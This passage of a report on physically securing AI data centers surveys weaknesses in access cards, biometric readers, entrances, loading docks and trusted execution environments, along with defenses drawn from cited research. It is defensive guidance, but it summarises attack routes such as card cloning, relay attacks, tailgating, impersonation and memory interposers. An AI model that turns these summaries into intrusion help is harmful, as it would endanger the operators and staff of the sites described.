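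Two-way wiring also lets the controller authenticate the card itself, so the reader, which is mounted on the less protected side of the door, doesn't need to hold the secret keys.

### How card systems have failed

MIFARE Classic, a card from the chipmaker NXP, has secret keys but uses them in a weak cipher. Researchers worked out the cipher in 2008, when NXP estimated that 200 million cards of the wider MIFARE family were in use. According to *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015), MIFARE Classic still controlled doors in ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations. Manufacturers had made hardened versions, but some flaws are in the way the card and reader communicate, so fixing them would make the card incompatible with existing readers.

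Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, found a hardware backdoor in a MIFARE Classic-compatible chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics had advertised as more secure. Anyone who knew about the backdoor could recover a card's keys within minutes. Older chips from several manufacturers shared a different backdoor key. Teuwen attributes the continued popularity of MIFARE Classic cards to the cost of replacing existing systems. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NXP recommends its newer MIFARE Plus and DESFire cards for new access systems that need strong security.

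HID's iCLASS cards were insecure because readers in many buildings contained the same master key. Meriac described the weakness in *Heart of Darkness* (2010) but withheld the keys to give customers time to switch to a more secure mode. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that HID had made the key harder to extract from new readers but, according to researchers, never changed it. Changing it would have required customers to modify or replace all their readers and cards.

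HID's next system, iCLASS SE, had a related weakness. DEF CON's *High Intensity Deconstruction* (2024), a summary of a hacker conference talk, says the system's readers are in most US government agencies and Fortune 500 companies. CISA's *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards* (2024), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, says that an attacker could extract keys from the cards technicians use to set up readers, then make new credentials. CISA knew of no attacks that used this flaw. The remedies include destroying unneeded configuration cards, making readers refuse changes from such cards, and replacing HID's standard key with one unique to the customer. CISA's *HID Global Encoders* (2024) covers a related flaw in the devices that write cards.

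A company that buys better cards can still be exposed if its readers accept the old ones. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) found that accepting old cards made HID's newer cards as vulnerable as 125 kHz cards on most HID readers. HID recommends disabling card types that a customer no longer uses. An operator replacing its cards should therefore set a date for its readers to stop accepting the old type.

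Hotel locks provide the clearest record of how long repairs take. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a pair of forged cards could open every door in a hotel that used Saflok locks. The flaw affected more than 3 million doors on 13,000 properties. The researchers told the manufacturer, dormakaba, in September 2022, and the first hotels received upgrades 14 months later. By March 2024, about 36% of the locks had been fixed or replaced, which left roughly 1.9 million vulnerable. Each hotel had to update or replace all its locks, reissue every card and upgrade the front desk's software and card writers.

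Upgraded Saflok hotels may use MIFARE Ultralight C cards, which also have weaknesses. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, 2026) showed that in some real deployments an attacker could reduce the number of possible keys from 2¹¹² to 2²⁸, about 268 million, few enough for a computer to try. The attack depends on how the hotel set up its cards, so not every upgraded hotel is necessarily vulnerable. Operators can prevent it by permanently locking the part of the card that stores the key, and should also give each card its own key and check for counterfeit chips. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* reported non-genuine chips in 35% of the 74 hotel cards sampled.

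Some products never get fixed. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "locks"* noted in September 2025 that Securam, which makes electronic safe locks, had no plans to patch locks it had already sold. An operator should settle who will pay for replacements before buying thousands of readers or locks.

Modern DESFire cards have resisted attacks much better. In *MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný reviewed published attacks and found that the main risks came from poor setup and key management. In one system, researchers made a working fake card in about three minutes because the software had generated predictable keys. Another system stored its master key in the reader's software, and a third used the same key for every card at a site. Přeučil and colleagues recommend a strong master key for each site, kept out of the readers, and a separate key for every card.

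Even a card with perfect encryption is open to a relay attack, in which an intruder passes radio messages between the door and a genuine card elsewhere, such as in its owner's pocket. With newer DESFire cards, the reader can measure the card's response time and reject late replies, but Přeučil and colleagues describe ways around that limit. A PIN or biometric check at the door helps because the card's owner isn't there to complete it.

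### How biometric readers decide

When someone enrolls in a biometric system, software turns a measurement of their body into a template, a compact set of numbers. At the door, a reader takes a new measurement and accepts the person if its similarity to the template is above a threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons in which the system accepts the wrong person, but the reader also turns away more employees.

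| Trait | What the reader measures | Advantage at a door | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Points where skin ridges end or split | Small, cheap readers | Worn or dry skin; people leave prints on whatever they touch |
| Iris | The texture of the colored ring around the pupil, under infrared light | Very distinctive, and works with gloves on | The person has to look into the camera from the right distance |
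| Face | Features that a neural network finds in an image | Fast and hands-free | Poor lighting; photos of employees are often public |
| Palm | Usually the veins, under infrared light | The veins are beneath the skin, so people don't leave copies behind | The person has to take off gloves and position the hand |

No biometric trait works for everyone. NIST notes, for example, that some cardholders can't provide fingerprints. The operator needs an equally strong alternative for these people, because an intruder can pretend to need a weaker one.

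Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a 2026 round of NIST's face recognition tests that included more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in a million. At that error rate, a system that 2,000 employees each used once a day would wrongly reject about 22 of them each day. Most could try again, but guards who deal with these rejections every day may become too willing to open the door by hand. The test photographs didn't come from door cameras, so an operator should measure the error rates at its own doors.

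### Checking one person or searching everyone

The false match rate has very different consequences depending on what the reader compares. In verification, people first claim an identity, usually by presenting a card, and the reader compares them with that one person's template. In identification, they claim nothing, and the system searches the templates of everyone enrolled. A stranger then has many chances to resemble somebody. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the system accepts the stranger is:

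1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

N is the number of people enrolled.

| Templates compared | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | False match rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |

If a system searches the templates of 2,000 enrolled people with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, there is an 86% chance that it will accept at least one of ten strangers who each try once. The search would need a false match rate of about 1 in 20 million to be as safe as verification, which checks a person against a single template, at 1 in 10,000.

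The simplest remedy is to require a card before the biometric scan. If an operator wants people to enter without a card, it can at least limit the biometric search at each door to the people allowed through it. RAND proposes limiting some direct access to model weights to 50 people, so the scanner at a room with that access would need to search only those people's templates, rather than the whole company's.

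The independence assumption is optimistic, because relatives and other people who look alike are more likely to match. Error rates can also differ between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Regulators found more false positives in stores serving predominantly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

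### Fake fingers, photos and face-swaps

False match rates measure how often a biometric reader wrongly matches strangers who make no effort to deceive it. In a presentation attack, an intruder shows the reader a fake or copied trait, such as a molded fingerprint, a printed photo or a face-swap video on a screen. Readers can check for fakes by measuring depth, infrared reflections or small movements.

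The international standard for testing these defenses is ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory reports how often each kind of fake gets through and how often the reader mistakes a real person for a fake. The standard sets no pass mark, so buyers should ask to see the results, not just ask whether a laboratory tested the reader. Even if all 150 fakes in a test fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 2% at a 95% confidence level. The result applies only to the kinds of fakes the laboratory tried. NIST tested 82 face algorithms and reported in 2023 that none detected all nine types of attack. Those algorithms had only ordinary images or video, while a good door reader also has a depth or infrared sensor.

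A face-swap is harder to use at a door than on a video call. The intruder has to hold a screen up to the reader's camera, and a depth sensor or a guard may detect it. An intruder could bypass the camera by feeding the fake video directly into the reader's electronics. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover that attack, and tamper alarms and encrypted wiring are better defenses against it. A face-swap may be more useful before the intruder reaches the site, if the company checks new contractors' identities over video.

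### Enrollment and removal

A biometric reader checks only whether a person matches the one who enrolled, so if a clerk enrolls an impostor under a real technician's name, the reader will accept the impostor, and a more accurate reader will do so more reliably. The operator should check identity documents in person and have one employee approve access while another issues the badge. Searching existing templates at enrollment can also reveal someone who has already enrolled under another name. NIST's federal card standard requires agencies to keep each person's enrollment data and card details in one account, which can help investigators trace a wrongly issued card to its source.

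Removing access often goes wrong too. HID and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, surveyed 500 IT and cybersecurity managers (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Of these, 94% were confident that their organization could revoke all of a departing employee's access within 24 hours, but 35% had experienced delays or failures in doing so in the previous two years. More than 10% of respondents still revoked credentials mostly or entirely by hand, according to ASIS International. HID sells products meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in the findings.

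Canceling a dismissed technician's card could take longer at a rented data center, where a subcontractor may not tell the company that controls the doors about the dismissal. Some door controllers also check cards against a stored list of valid ones, so a canceled card may keep working until the list is next updated. NIST accepts stored lists where a live check isn't practical, provided that they are updated regularly. Operators should test revocation by canceling a card and timing how long each door continues to accept it.

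### Biometric privacy law

Employees can't replace their irises the way a company can replace a stolen card, so some laws restrict how employers collect and keep biometric data. In Illinois, private companies must explain in writing what they are collecting and why, get written consent, and publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. For a site with 2,000 employees, damages could total $2 million to $10 million, even if nobody stole any data.

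European Union law prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Employees' consent may not be enough, because they may feel unable to refuse. Storing each employee's biometric template only on their own card avoids a central database that thieves could copy. The system then has to check a digital signature on the template, because an intruder might otherwise replace it with their own.

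### What a second factor adds

A copied card always opens a door that checks only the card. If the reader also verifies a fingerprint with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger with that card has about a 0.01% chance per attempt. An intruder with a fake fingerprint would also need the matching card. RAND recommends a second factor at critical areas partly to reduce the risk from cloned badges. A second factor also makes borrowed cards less useful. Many security professionals in the ASIS International survey wanted their organizations to handle card sharing better.

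Route Fifty's *NIST guidance on PIV cards* (2008) describes a graded approach, with one authentication factor for controlled areas, two for more limited areas and at least three for the most restricted. At an AI data center, that could mean a card at the building's outer door, a card and iris scan at the data hall, and a card, PIN and iris scan at the room where staff can access the model weights.

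A second factor adds less security when one mistake can defeat both factors. A stolen badge may carry its owner's photo and fingerprints, which a thief could try to use to fool a biometric reader. If the reader checks the fingerprint itself and sends only a card number over Wiegand, someone who copies that number from the wire may not need the finger. A second factor also doesn't stop an impostor whom staff enrolled or a former employee whose access is still active, because both can pass every check.

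## Letting one person through at a time

A badge reader checks only the person who presents a badge. If a technician badges in and a stranger follows before the door closes, the stranger gets in even though the reader worked correctly. Security staff call this tailgating. The entry log records only the technician. An alarm for a door left open too long helps only if the follower is slow enough to trigger it.

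The badge holder may also be cooperating with the intruder. Boon Edam's *Security solutions*, a page from a manufacturer of security entrances, describes two people entering together on one badge, either as friends or because one is threatening the other. Training might make a careless employee more careful, but it won't stop an accomplice, so the entrance itself has to limit how many people pass.

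### Turnstiles, revolving doors and mantraps

Once an ordinary door opens, any number of people can walk through. A full-height turnstile has rotating bars that should admit one person per turn, but Security Today's *It's Not Just A Turnstile* (2017) notes that two people can squeeze through together, and the turnstile has no sensors to detect it. An optical turnstile has sensors and alerts guards when someone follows another person too closely. Its low barriers won't stop someone willing to set off the alarm, so a guard has to be near enough to respond.

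A security revolving door has separate compartments, and overhead sensors check that each holds only one person. A mantrap, or portal, has two interlocked doors with a small space between them. The door hardware website iDigHardware (2025) describes a simple version in which a switch on each door detects when that door is open, and the other door stays locked until it closes.

| Entrance | People per minute | Time for 600 people to use one entrance | How a second person might get through |
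|---|---|---|---|
| Full-height turnstile | 18 | 33 minutes | Squeezing into the same compartment |
| Optical turnstile with fast gates | Up to 60 | 10 minutes | Following closely or climbing over, which should set off an alarm |
| Security revolving door | Up to 48 | 12.5 minutes | Sharing a compartment, if the sensors miss it |
| Mantrap with a 15-second cycle | 4 | 150 minutes | Standing in the mantrap together, if the sensors miss it |

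The turnstile rate comes from Security Today. The rates for fast gates and revolving doors come from Gunnebo's *How to compare entrance security flow rates*. Gunnebo, which makes such entrances, gives these rates as maximums, so a site that adds an iris scan should expect fewer people per minute.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the slowest type at all Red Zone entry points: mantraps with interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and anti-tailgating sensors. Because the draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times, the operator needs a procedure for when the first has passed through the mantrap and the second hasn't.

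Google's circle-lock portals also admit one person at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Fortress Google* (2016) describes a further security corridor that people must pass through to reach the server floor. Google applies the same rule to vehicles. Wong writes that a gate has to close before the next vehicle can badge in.

Software can add another check, known as anti-passback, by recording whether each badge is inside or outside. If someone enters and passes their badge back to a friend, the reader refuses it because its owner hasn't left. Anti-passback can also expose a copied badge, since the system will refuse either the original or the copy, whichever tries to enter second. An employee who tailgated in will have trouble badging out, which gives employees a reason to badge individually even when a colleague is holding the door. But the rule applies only to badges, so a stranger who follows someone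 in and later follows someone out never triggers it.

### Counting the people in a mantrap

If two people step into a mantrap together and one passes the checks, both can walk out the other side, because an interlock doesn't count people. The mantrap therefore needs a way to detect whether it holds only one person.

The most obvious solution is a scale in the floor, but weight is an unreliable way to count people. A limit of 130 kilograms would let through two people who weigh 60 kilograms each and stop a 110-kilogram technician carrying 25 kilograms of tools. The system could instead compare each person's weight with a recorded value, but tools and winter coats would still cause errors. *Detection of Critical Number of People in Interlocked Doors* (Nesi and Pantaleo, 2015) rejects scales for bank entrances because they give wrong results for heavy people, need frequent adjustment and work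 best with people whose weight is already on record.

Light beams across the mantrap are cheap, but two people pressed together may interrupt them the same way one person does. An overhead camera gives more information, and a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each surface below it, can pick out separate heads and shoulders. Both can miss someone crouching beneath another person. Floor sensors can detect extra feet, unless the second person keeps theirs off the ground.

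Nesi and Pantaleo mounted six microwave units in the roof of a curved glass bank door. Each unit transmitted in turn while the other five received, and software used the reflections to estimate how much of the space was occupied. They were particularly concerned about a robber holding an employee tightly, because the pair can look like one large person. If the system detects two people, Nesi and Pantaleo suggest that it call security, reopen the outer door to let the pair out, or both.

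Combining two kinds of sensor closes some of these gaps. If the mantrap opens only when both sensors detect only one person, an intruder has to fool both, but the mantrap will also reject more employees who are alone.

### How many portals a site needs

A mantrap that takes 15 seconds per person can admit 120 people in half an hour. If 600 workers have to enter in that time, the site needs five mantraps. This assumes that the workers arrive evenly, every check succeeds the first time and no mantrap breaks down.

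None of those assumptions is likely to hold every morning. Suppose 300 of the 600 workers arrive in the first ten minutes. Five portals can let 200 of them through in that time, which leaves 100 people in line, and the last of them will wait five minutes. If one portal is out of service, the line grows to 140 and the wait to almost nine minutes. If a night shift of 600 leaves through the same portals in the same half hour, the site needs ten portals.

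False rejections also take up time. If the sensors wrongly reject 7% of attempts by people who are alone, 600 workers will need about 645 cycles, and five portals will take 32 minutes instead of 30 to let them all in.

When the line at a portal is long, employees may prop open a side door or let colleagues follow them in. A guard may open the door beside the portal and wave through anyone with a badge. An intruder who knows about the morning rush can then walk in with the crowd. An operator that buys too few portals may therefore be less secure than if it had installed a faster, weaker entrance.

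The easiest way to shorten the line is to send fewer people through the slow entrance. Boon Edam's *Prevent Unauthorized Entry* recommends portals mostly for sensitive areas with little traffic and revolving doors where many people pass. A data center could put revolving doors at the building entrance and mantraps at the data halls. SiliconANGLE reported that fewer than 1% of Google's employees were authorized to enter its data centers, so most of them never join the line.

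Mantraps are harder to use in offices that count as Red Zones, because hundreds of researchers might have to pass through them every morning. Staggered starting times and a spare portal would help. The operator should also require a supervisor to approve each bypass of a portal. It should keep a record of these bypasses, because frequent ones are a sign that the entrance is too small.

### How often intruders get past people

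The best-documented tests of doors were at airports. In the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Aviation Security* (2000), testers tried to enter secure areas at eight major US airports 173 times between December 1998 and April 1999, and succeeded 117 times (68%). In 12 cases they were seated aboard an aircraft, ready for departure, when the test ended. Most of the entries that led to an aircraft would have failed if employees had made sure doors closed behind them, challenged people who followed them in, or properly controlled cargo areas and vehicle gates.

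The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then ran about 3,000 tests of its own at 79 airports and reported a dramatic improvement, because in 96% of them its agents didn't spend at least three minutes aboard an aircraft unchallenged. The inspectors reviewed the data and found that the agents had still entered secure areas 56% of the time. That rate was 40% in follow-up tests at 10 airports around the turn of the year, and 31% at 83 airports in February and March 2000.

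The decline suggests that repeated testing and correction help, but the FAA didn't test the same airports each time, so the figures don't show how much they help. One airport kept failing until it posted guards at the doors, after which it controlled access effectively.

These tests are more than 25 years old and predate the security changes that followed the September 11 attacks. The tests also included routes other than tailgating, and far fewer people pass through a data center's doors than an airport's. They are better evidence of how ordinary doors fail than of how often a modern data center's doors would fail. Still, if a data center had three such doors in a row and each independently let through 68% of intruders, 31% would get through all three.

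Impersonation has worked even more reliably. In 2000, undercover agents from the General Accounting Office, which conducts investigations for the US Congress, carried fake law enforcement credentials to 19 federal sites and two airports. According to *Security: Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000), they got into all 21, 18 of them on the first attempt, and nobody challenged their credentials. Guards can't recognize every genuine badge by sight, so they need to call the agency or company that supposedly sent the visitor, using a number they already have.

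At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 staff members, then had students try to steal them. The staff had instructions to chain the laptops to their desks and lock their doors. The students succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to the university's *Stealing for science* (2012). Some found unlocked rooms, while others persuaded cleaners or caretakers to open a door, or posed as technicians. This matters for a data center because cleaners often have keys to many rooms but may not know who belongs in each one.

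Recent evidence is thinner. Caltech (2026) reviewed camera footage after intruders entered its student residences and found that many had followed residents in or been let in by students, but it didn't publish a count. Surveys by companies that sell entrance systems are even less informative about how often tailgating succeeds. Alcatraz (2026) measured familiarity with the term, and found that 58% of 2,000 US adults hadn't heard "tailgating" used in a security sense. In a Boon Edam survey reported in Security Magazine's *Tailgating*, 69% of security executives thought such breaches were holding steady or increasing, but they based their answers on what they had seen in the media.

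### Why people hold doors, and what training changes

People hold doors out of politeness and find it awkward to challenge strangers. Joseph Santamaria and David Rosenbaum filmed people at the door of a university building and found that they held it longer when two people were following than when one was. Followers walked faster when they noticed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice*, the researchers think people try to reduce everyone's combined effort. If they are right, someone carrying a heavy box should be especially likely to get help, because opening the door would take them more effort than usual.

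Uniforms and official-looking badges give people a reason not to ask questions, but it's unclear how much difference they make. The undercover agents had no comparison group without credentials. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to ask 118 employees for their office keys. Half of those asking claimed authority, and this had no significant effect.

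Training helped. Bullee and colleagues randomly chose half the employees to receive information about this kind of deception beforehand, and 37% of that group handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. People also overestimate their own caution. Only 3% of academics in a Dutch survey thought they would give a stranger their key, according to CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of the research.

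The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the training and the request. CREST recommends regular training with new material, because repeating the same message can be ineffective or even counterproductive. It also recommends training new employees when they start.

An intruder who can ask several employees has good odds even if they were trained recently. If three trained employees each had an independent 37% chance of giving up a key, someone who asked all three would have a 75% chance of getting at least one. A refusal helps much more if the employee also reports the request right away, so that guards can find the intruder before he or she tries again. Employees also need an easy way to refuse, such as "Everyone has to badge in here," which is less awkward than an accusation, especially if managers follow the same rule.

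### Loading docks and equipment doors

A server rack doesn't fit through a mantrap, so every data center also has larger openings, which people can use to bypass the mantraps. The airport inspectors listed cargo facilities and vehicle gates among the places where employees had failed to restrict entry. A data center's loading dock similarly has strangers, heavy boxes and doors that stay open for a long time.

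One solution is a separate airlock for materials, with a large door on each side and an interlock that keeps both from being open at once. The driver unloads into the airlock and leaves. Guards close the outer door, check the delivery against the order, and make sure nobody is hiding in a crate or behind the equipment. Staff open the inner door from the protected side only after the guards have finished. Staff enter and leave through the mantrap, so nobody can use a delivery to avoid the badge and biometric checks.

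Google follows a similar principle by isolating its dock and requiring a guard at every shipment. The guard has to watch outgoing shipments as carefully as deliveries, because a discarded server may still contain a drive.

Equipment doors that staff use only a few times a year can stay locked and alarmed between uses. When one has to stay open for hours, such as while contractors replace a cooling unit, the alarm is useless and the operator needs a guard at the opening.

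### Emergency exits

Fire safety rules require that people can get out quickly, but they usually don't require letting others in. The badge reader on an ordinary door controls only entry. According to the lock manufacturer SDC (2022), the door's hardware lets people leave freely whatever the state of the access control system. An emergency exit can have no outside handle.

Someone inside can still open an emergency exit for an accomplice or leave through it with stolen equipment. Guards can use door alarms and cameras to see which exit has opened and who used it, but they have to get there in time. Safety codes allow some buildings to use a delayed-egress lock, which sounds an alarm when someone pushes the door and typically keeps it shut for 15 seconds. A fire alarm releases the lock immediately. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a nearby guard to reach the door, but probably not for one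 on the other side of a large campus.

Mantraps are more difficult because an interlock can slow people down or trap them during an escape. US model building codes had no general rules for them outside prisons and similar buildings, so local officials had to approve each one, with inconsistent results. The International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the codes that many US states and cities adopt, has approved a section on "control vestibules" for its 2027 edition. iDigHardware (2026) reports that a similar proposal for the Life Safety Code, a separate model code, failed. The new ICC rules apply only where a state or city adopts them.

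ICC's *E61-24 Control Vestibules* (2024), a proposed text for the new section, called for doors that close by themselves and swing in the direction of escape. If the mantrap served a room with a hazardous-materials alarm, that alarm would have to release the interlock. An earlier committee draft, ICC's *Control Vestibules* (2023), also prohibited escape routes from passing through more than one mantrap. Under that limit, a site with one mantrap at the data hall and another at the building entrance would need an emergency exit from the hall that avoids at least one of them, with alarms and guards to protect that exit.

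Revolving doors create a similar opening because codes generally require a hinged door beside them. BHMA, a trade association for door hardware manufacturers, lists this requirement among the items being revised for 2027, though it describes the change as mainly editorial. The hinged door needs its own alarm, and staff shouldn't use it as a shortcut when the revolving door is busy.

A fire alarm can open many exits at once and draw guards away from their posts. An intruder might exploit a real fire or cause a false alarm. Guards should therefore watch the exits from outside during an evacuation, if it is safe. Afterward, they should search the protected area and send everyone back in through the mantraps, even if 600 people have to wait in line.

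## Separating and locking the halls, cages and racks

An electrician who has passed through a data center's mantraps rarely needs to be near the servers, so operators divide the inside of the building into security zones, each with its own boundary and list of people allowed in. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen badge can then enter only part of the site.

### Who needs to be where

Published guides grade spaces by how much protection they need. *GCPSG-015* (2024), from Canada's national police, the RCMP, divides government buildings into zones that include public, reception, operations and high security. The international standard *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (ISO/IEC, 2024) assigns Protection Classes to the spaces within a data center. A customer should therefore ask which class applies to the room that holds its servers, not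 just to the building.

| Area | Who works there | What an intruder could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Managers, administrators, sometimes researchers | Use an unlocked computer or steal a laptop |
| Security room | Guards and alarm operators | Watch the cameras, silence alarms or unlock doors |
| Loading area | Drivers and warehouse staff | Bring in altered equipment or take out a drive |
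| Power and cooling plant | Electricians, mechanics and suppliers | Shut down the halls |
| Data hall | Server and network technicians | Reach any rack that has no lock of its own |
| Cage | Technicians for one customer or system | Reach that customer's racks |
| Rack | The few technicians assigned to its machines | Open a machine, remove a drive or attach a device |

The list of people allowed through each door generally gets shorter closer to the machines. The security room also needs a short list, because someone there may be able to open the other doors. Seniority isn't a reason to be on any list. An executive who never repairs servers, for example, doesn't need access to the racks.

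### Keeping plant workers away from the servers

Suppose a site has 40 server technicians and 60 electricians, mechanics and cooling specialists. All 100 people need access to the data hall if the cooling units stand inside it, but only the 40 technicians do if the units stand in a service corridor along the outside of the hall. With the units in the corridor, guards have a reason to investigate if an electrician tries to badge into the hall.

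Server technicians don't need access to the plant rooms, where closing a single valve could shut down a hall. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* lists utility and support rooms as soft targets, along with unprotected internal zones. It's a trade article, but the concern is reasonable because an operator focused mainly on data theft may put its best locks elsewhere.

Data center designers often call the computer rooms "white space" and the mechanical and electrical rooms "gray space". In *The Data Center Industry Is Using the Wrong Spatial Model*, jasonagee argues that this division no longer describes the largest AI sites. Liquid cooling may be one reason. AI chips produce so much heat that many new halls pipe liquid to metal plates mounted on the chips, so the plumbing continues into the racks. To fix a leaking hose inside a rack, someone who understands plumbing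 has to work next to machines that hold model weights.

Operators can still keep most plant workers out of the hall by putting the pumps and heat exchangers in a separate room and training server technicians to replace the hoses in the racks. For harder repairs, a plumber needs an escort. Valves that close from outside the hall let staff stop a leak while the escort is on the way. Without them, everyone has a reason to skip the escort, because water is leaking near expensive equipment.

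### A cage in a shared building

Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centers. An attacker may only have to walk into such a building and plant a spying device near the target.

The usual barrier between customers is a cage, a metal mesh enclosure with a locked door. It stops people from wandering over to someone else's racks, but it can leave gaps:

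- Above the ceiling. A cage may stop at a suspended ceiling while the space above continues across the hall. The landlord can extend the mesh to the structural ceiling or put a roof on the cage.
- Below the floor. Many halls have raised floors with room for cables and cold air underneath. The cage needs a barrier there too, one that lets the air through.
- Shared technicians. The landlord's staff may hold keys to every cage so that they can respond to a fire or restart a customer's server. The customer can install its own lock and camera, keep the emergency key in a sealed box, and require the landlord to report every use.

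Even after a customer fixes all of these problems, people can still see in through the mesh, so screens and equipment labels should face away from it. The racks also need their own locks in case someone gets through the mesh.

ICD 705, the SCIF directive, requires a complete enclosure as a baseline. The table compares a basic cage with the version of those rules in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

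| Feature | Basic cage in a shared hall | ICD 705 construction in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Mesh, possibly with gaps above and below | Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier |
| Pipes, ducts and cables | May run through the cage from the rest of the hall | Every opening must preserve the barrier |
| View inside | People can see through the mesh | No windows, unless safety codes require them; those can't open and must block radio signals and views inside |
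| Signals from equipment | Ordinary mesh isn't designed to contain them | Radio shielding and separate power conditioning |
| Alarms | Depend on the contract | Sensors at every entry point and motion detection inside |

A landlord can put up a cage in an existing hall fairly quickly. A continuous enclosure is much harder to add later, because its walls have to meet the structure above and below, and hundreds of pipes and cables may already be in the way. An operator that might need ICD 705 construction should include the enclosure in the original design, even if it installs some of the equipment later.

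### Red Zones, Black Zones and weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues separate Red Zones from Black Zones by network access, so even a cooling plant next to the data hall can be a Black Zone if its control computers have no connection to the protected network. Mechanics could then work there without the escorts that the draft requires in Red Zones.

The weight enclaves have stricter software rules than the rest of the protected network. All code must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run there, and nobody may write and run programs interactively inside them. Most experiments run elsewhere in the protected network. These rules also shorten the physical access list, because researchers have less reason to visit the machines.

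A hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data makes stealing the weights over the network very slow. The draft doesn't set a rate, but at 1 megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 185 days. The limit doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a drive, so the enclave's walls and exit checks have to be as strong as its network boundary.

Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run in hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

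The draft bans wireless devices and conferencing equipment, including cameras and microphones, from Red Zones, which could conflict with practice at commercial data centers. Microsoft, for example, records the front and back of every rack. An operator that applied the ban to security cameras would lose such footage and have to rely more on rack alarms and on the people in the room watching one another.

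The draft leaves open how far to separate an enclave from other systems. A separate rack is cheapest, but technicians for other systems would work within reach of it. A separate room keeps them out. A separate building could also have its own power and cooling, so a fault or an intruder in another building's plant rooms wouldn't shut down the enclave.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole facilities designed to run trained models at SL5, with strict internal partitions, one-way data links and restricted physical access. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology. But it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their fixed software and limited connections would make them impractical for many other uses.

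### How Google protects a rack

To protect machines from someone already on the server floor, Google removes or disables exposed ports and restricts the rest through firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, so an intruder can't simply plug in a USB stick. Google also encrypts stored data and monitors drives for tampering. It puts some whole racks behind locked, alarmed doors, but doesn't say how many.

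Small management computers inside the machines report events such as login attempts, newly attached devices and tamper alarms. Google's systems combine these reports to pick out the few that need immediate action. Google's example is a rack door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case. Software on that machine can then shut down sensitive services and wipe its data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or another data center.

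Combining alarms matters because technicians open racks often. If they open each rack in a 1,000-rack hall once a month, that makes about 33 openings a day, nearly all for repairs. A system that wiped a machine at every opening would be useless. But if the system ignores openings during scheduled repairs, a dishonest technician could wait for a genuine work order. Operators can address this by moving sensitive work off a machine and wiping the machine before anyone opens it, even for approved repairs.

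Automatic wiping also makes sabotage easier, because someone who wants to interrupt a training run might only need to set off the right alarms. The developer can restart from a saved copy, so the loss may be hours of computing rather than the model. A company that mainly fears theft should probably accept that risk, while one that runs an emergency service may want a guard to confirm the alarm before the wipe starts.

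### Can an attacker at the machine get the data?

Google says that because of these automatic defenses, an attacker who gets physical access to a machine "can't extract any data" or move from it to other systems. But RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against someone with physical access.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's warning about encryption doesn't cover a machine that also detects the intruder and wipes itself. But Google's claim has no exceptions, and Google supports it with a description of the controls rather than test results. The claim holds only if the sensors detect every method of attack and the wipe finishes before the attacker gets anything useful. Even a brief delay could matter, because an encryption key is so small.

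RAND's position is safer for planning. An operator that believes Google's claim might relax the rules for the server floor. If the sensors then missed an intruder, the last protection would be the encryption inside the machine, which researchers have since shown can be weak.

### The 2025 attacks on protected computing

Many server processors can encrypt part of their memory and keep other software out of it, including software controlled by the cloud provider. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment, and cloud providers sell the service as confidential computing. The processor can also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of the code it is running. Customers can check this report remotely before sending any secrets.

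In 2025, researchers defeated these protections with small circuit boards inserted between the processor and its memory. One board cost less than 50 euros and worked against Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The university says an attacker could reach a server through maintenance staff, for example. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

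The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, a basic weakness that lets an observer recognize repeated values without knowing the key. According to Chuang and colleagues, this encryption is weaker than an earlier design's, a tradeoff made to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption with a software update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

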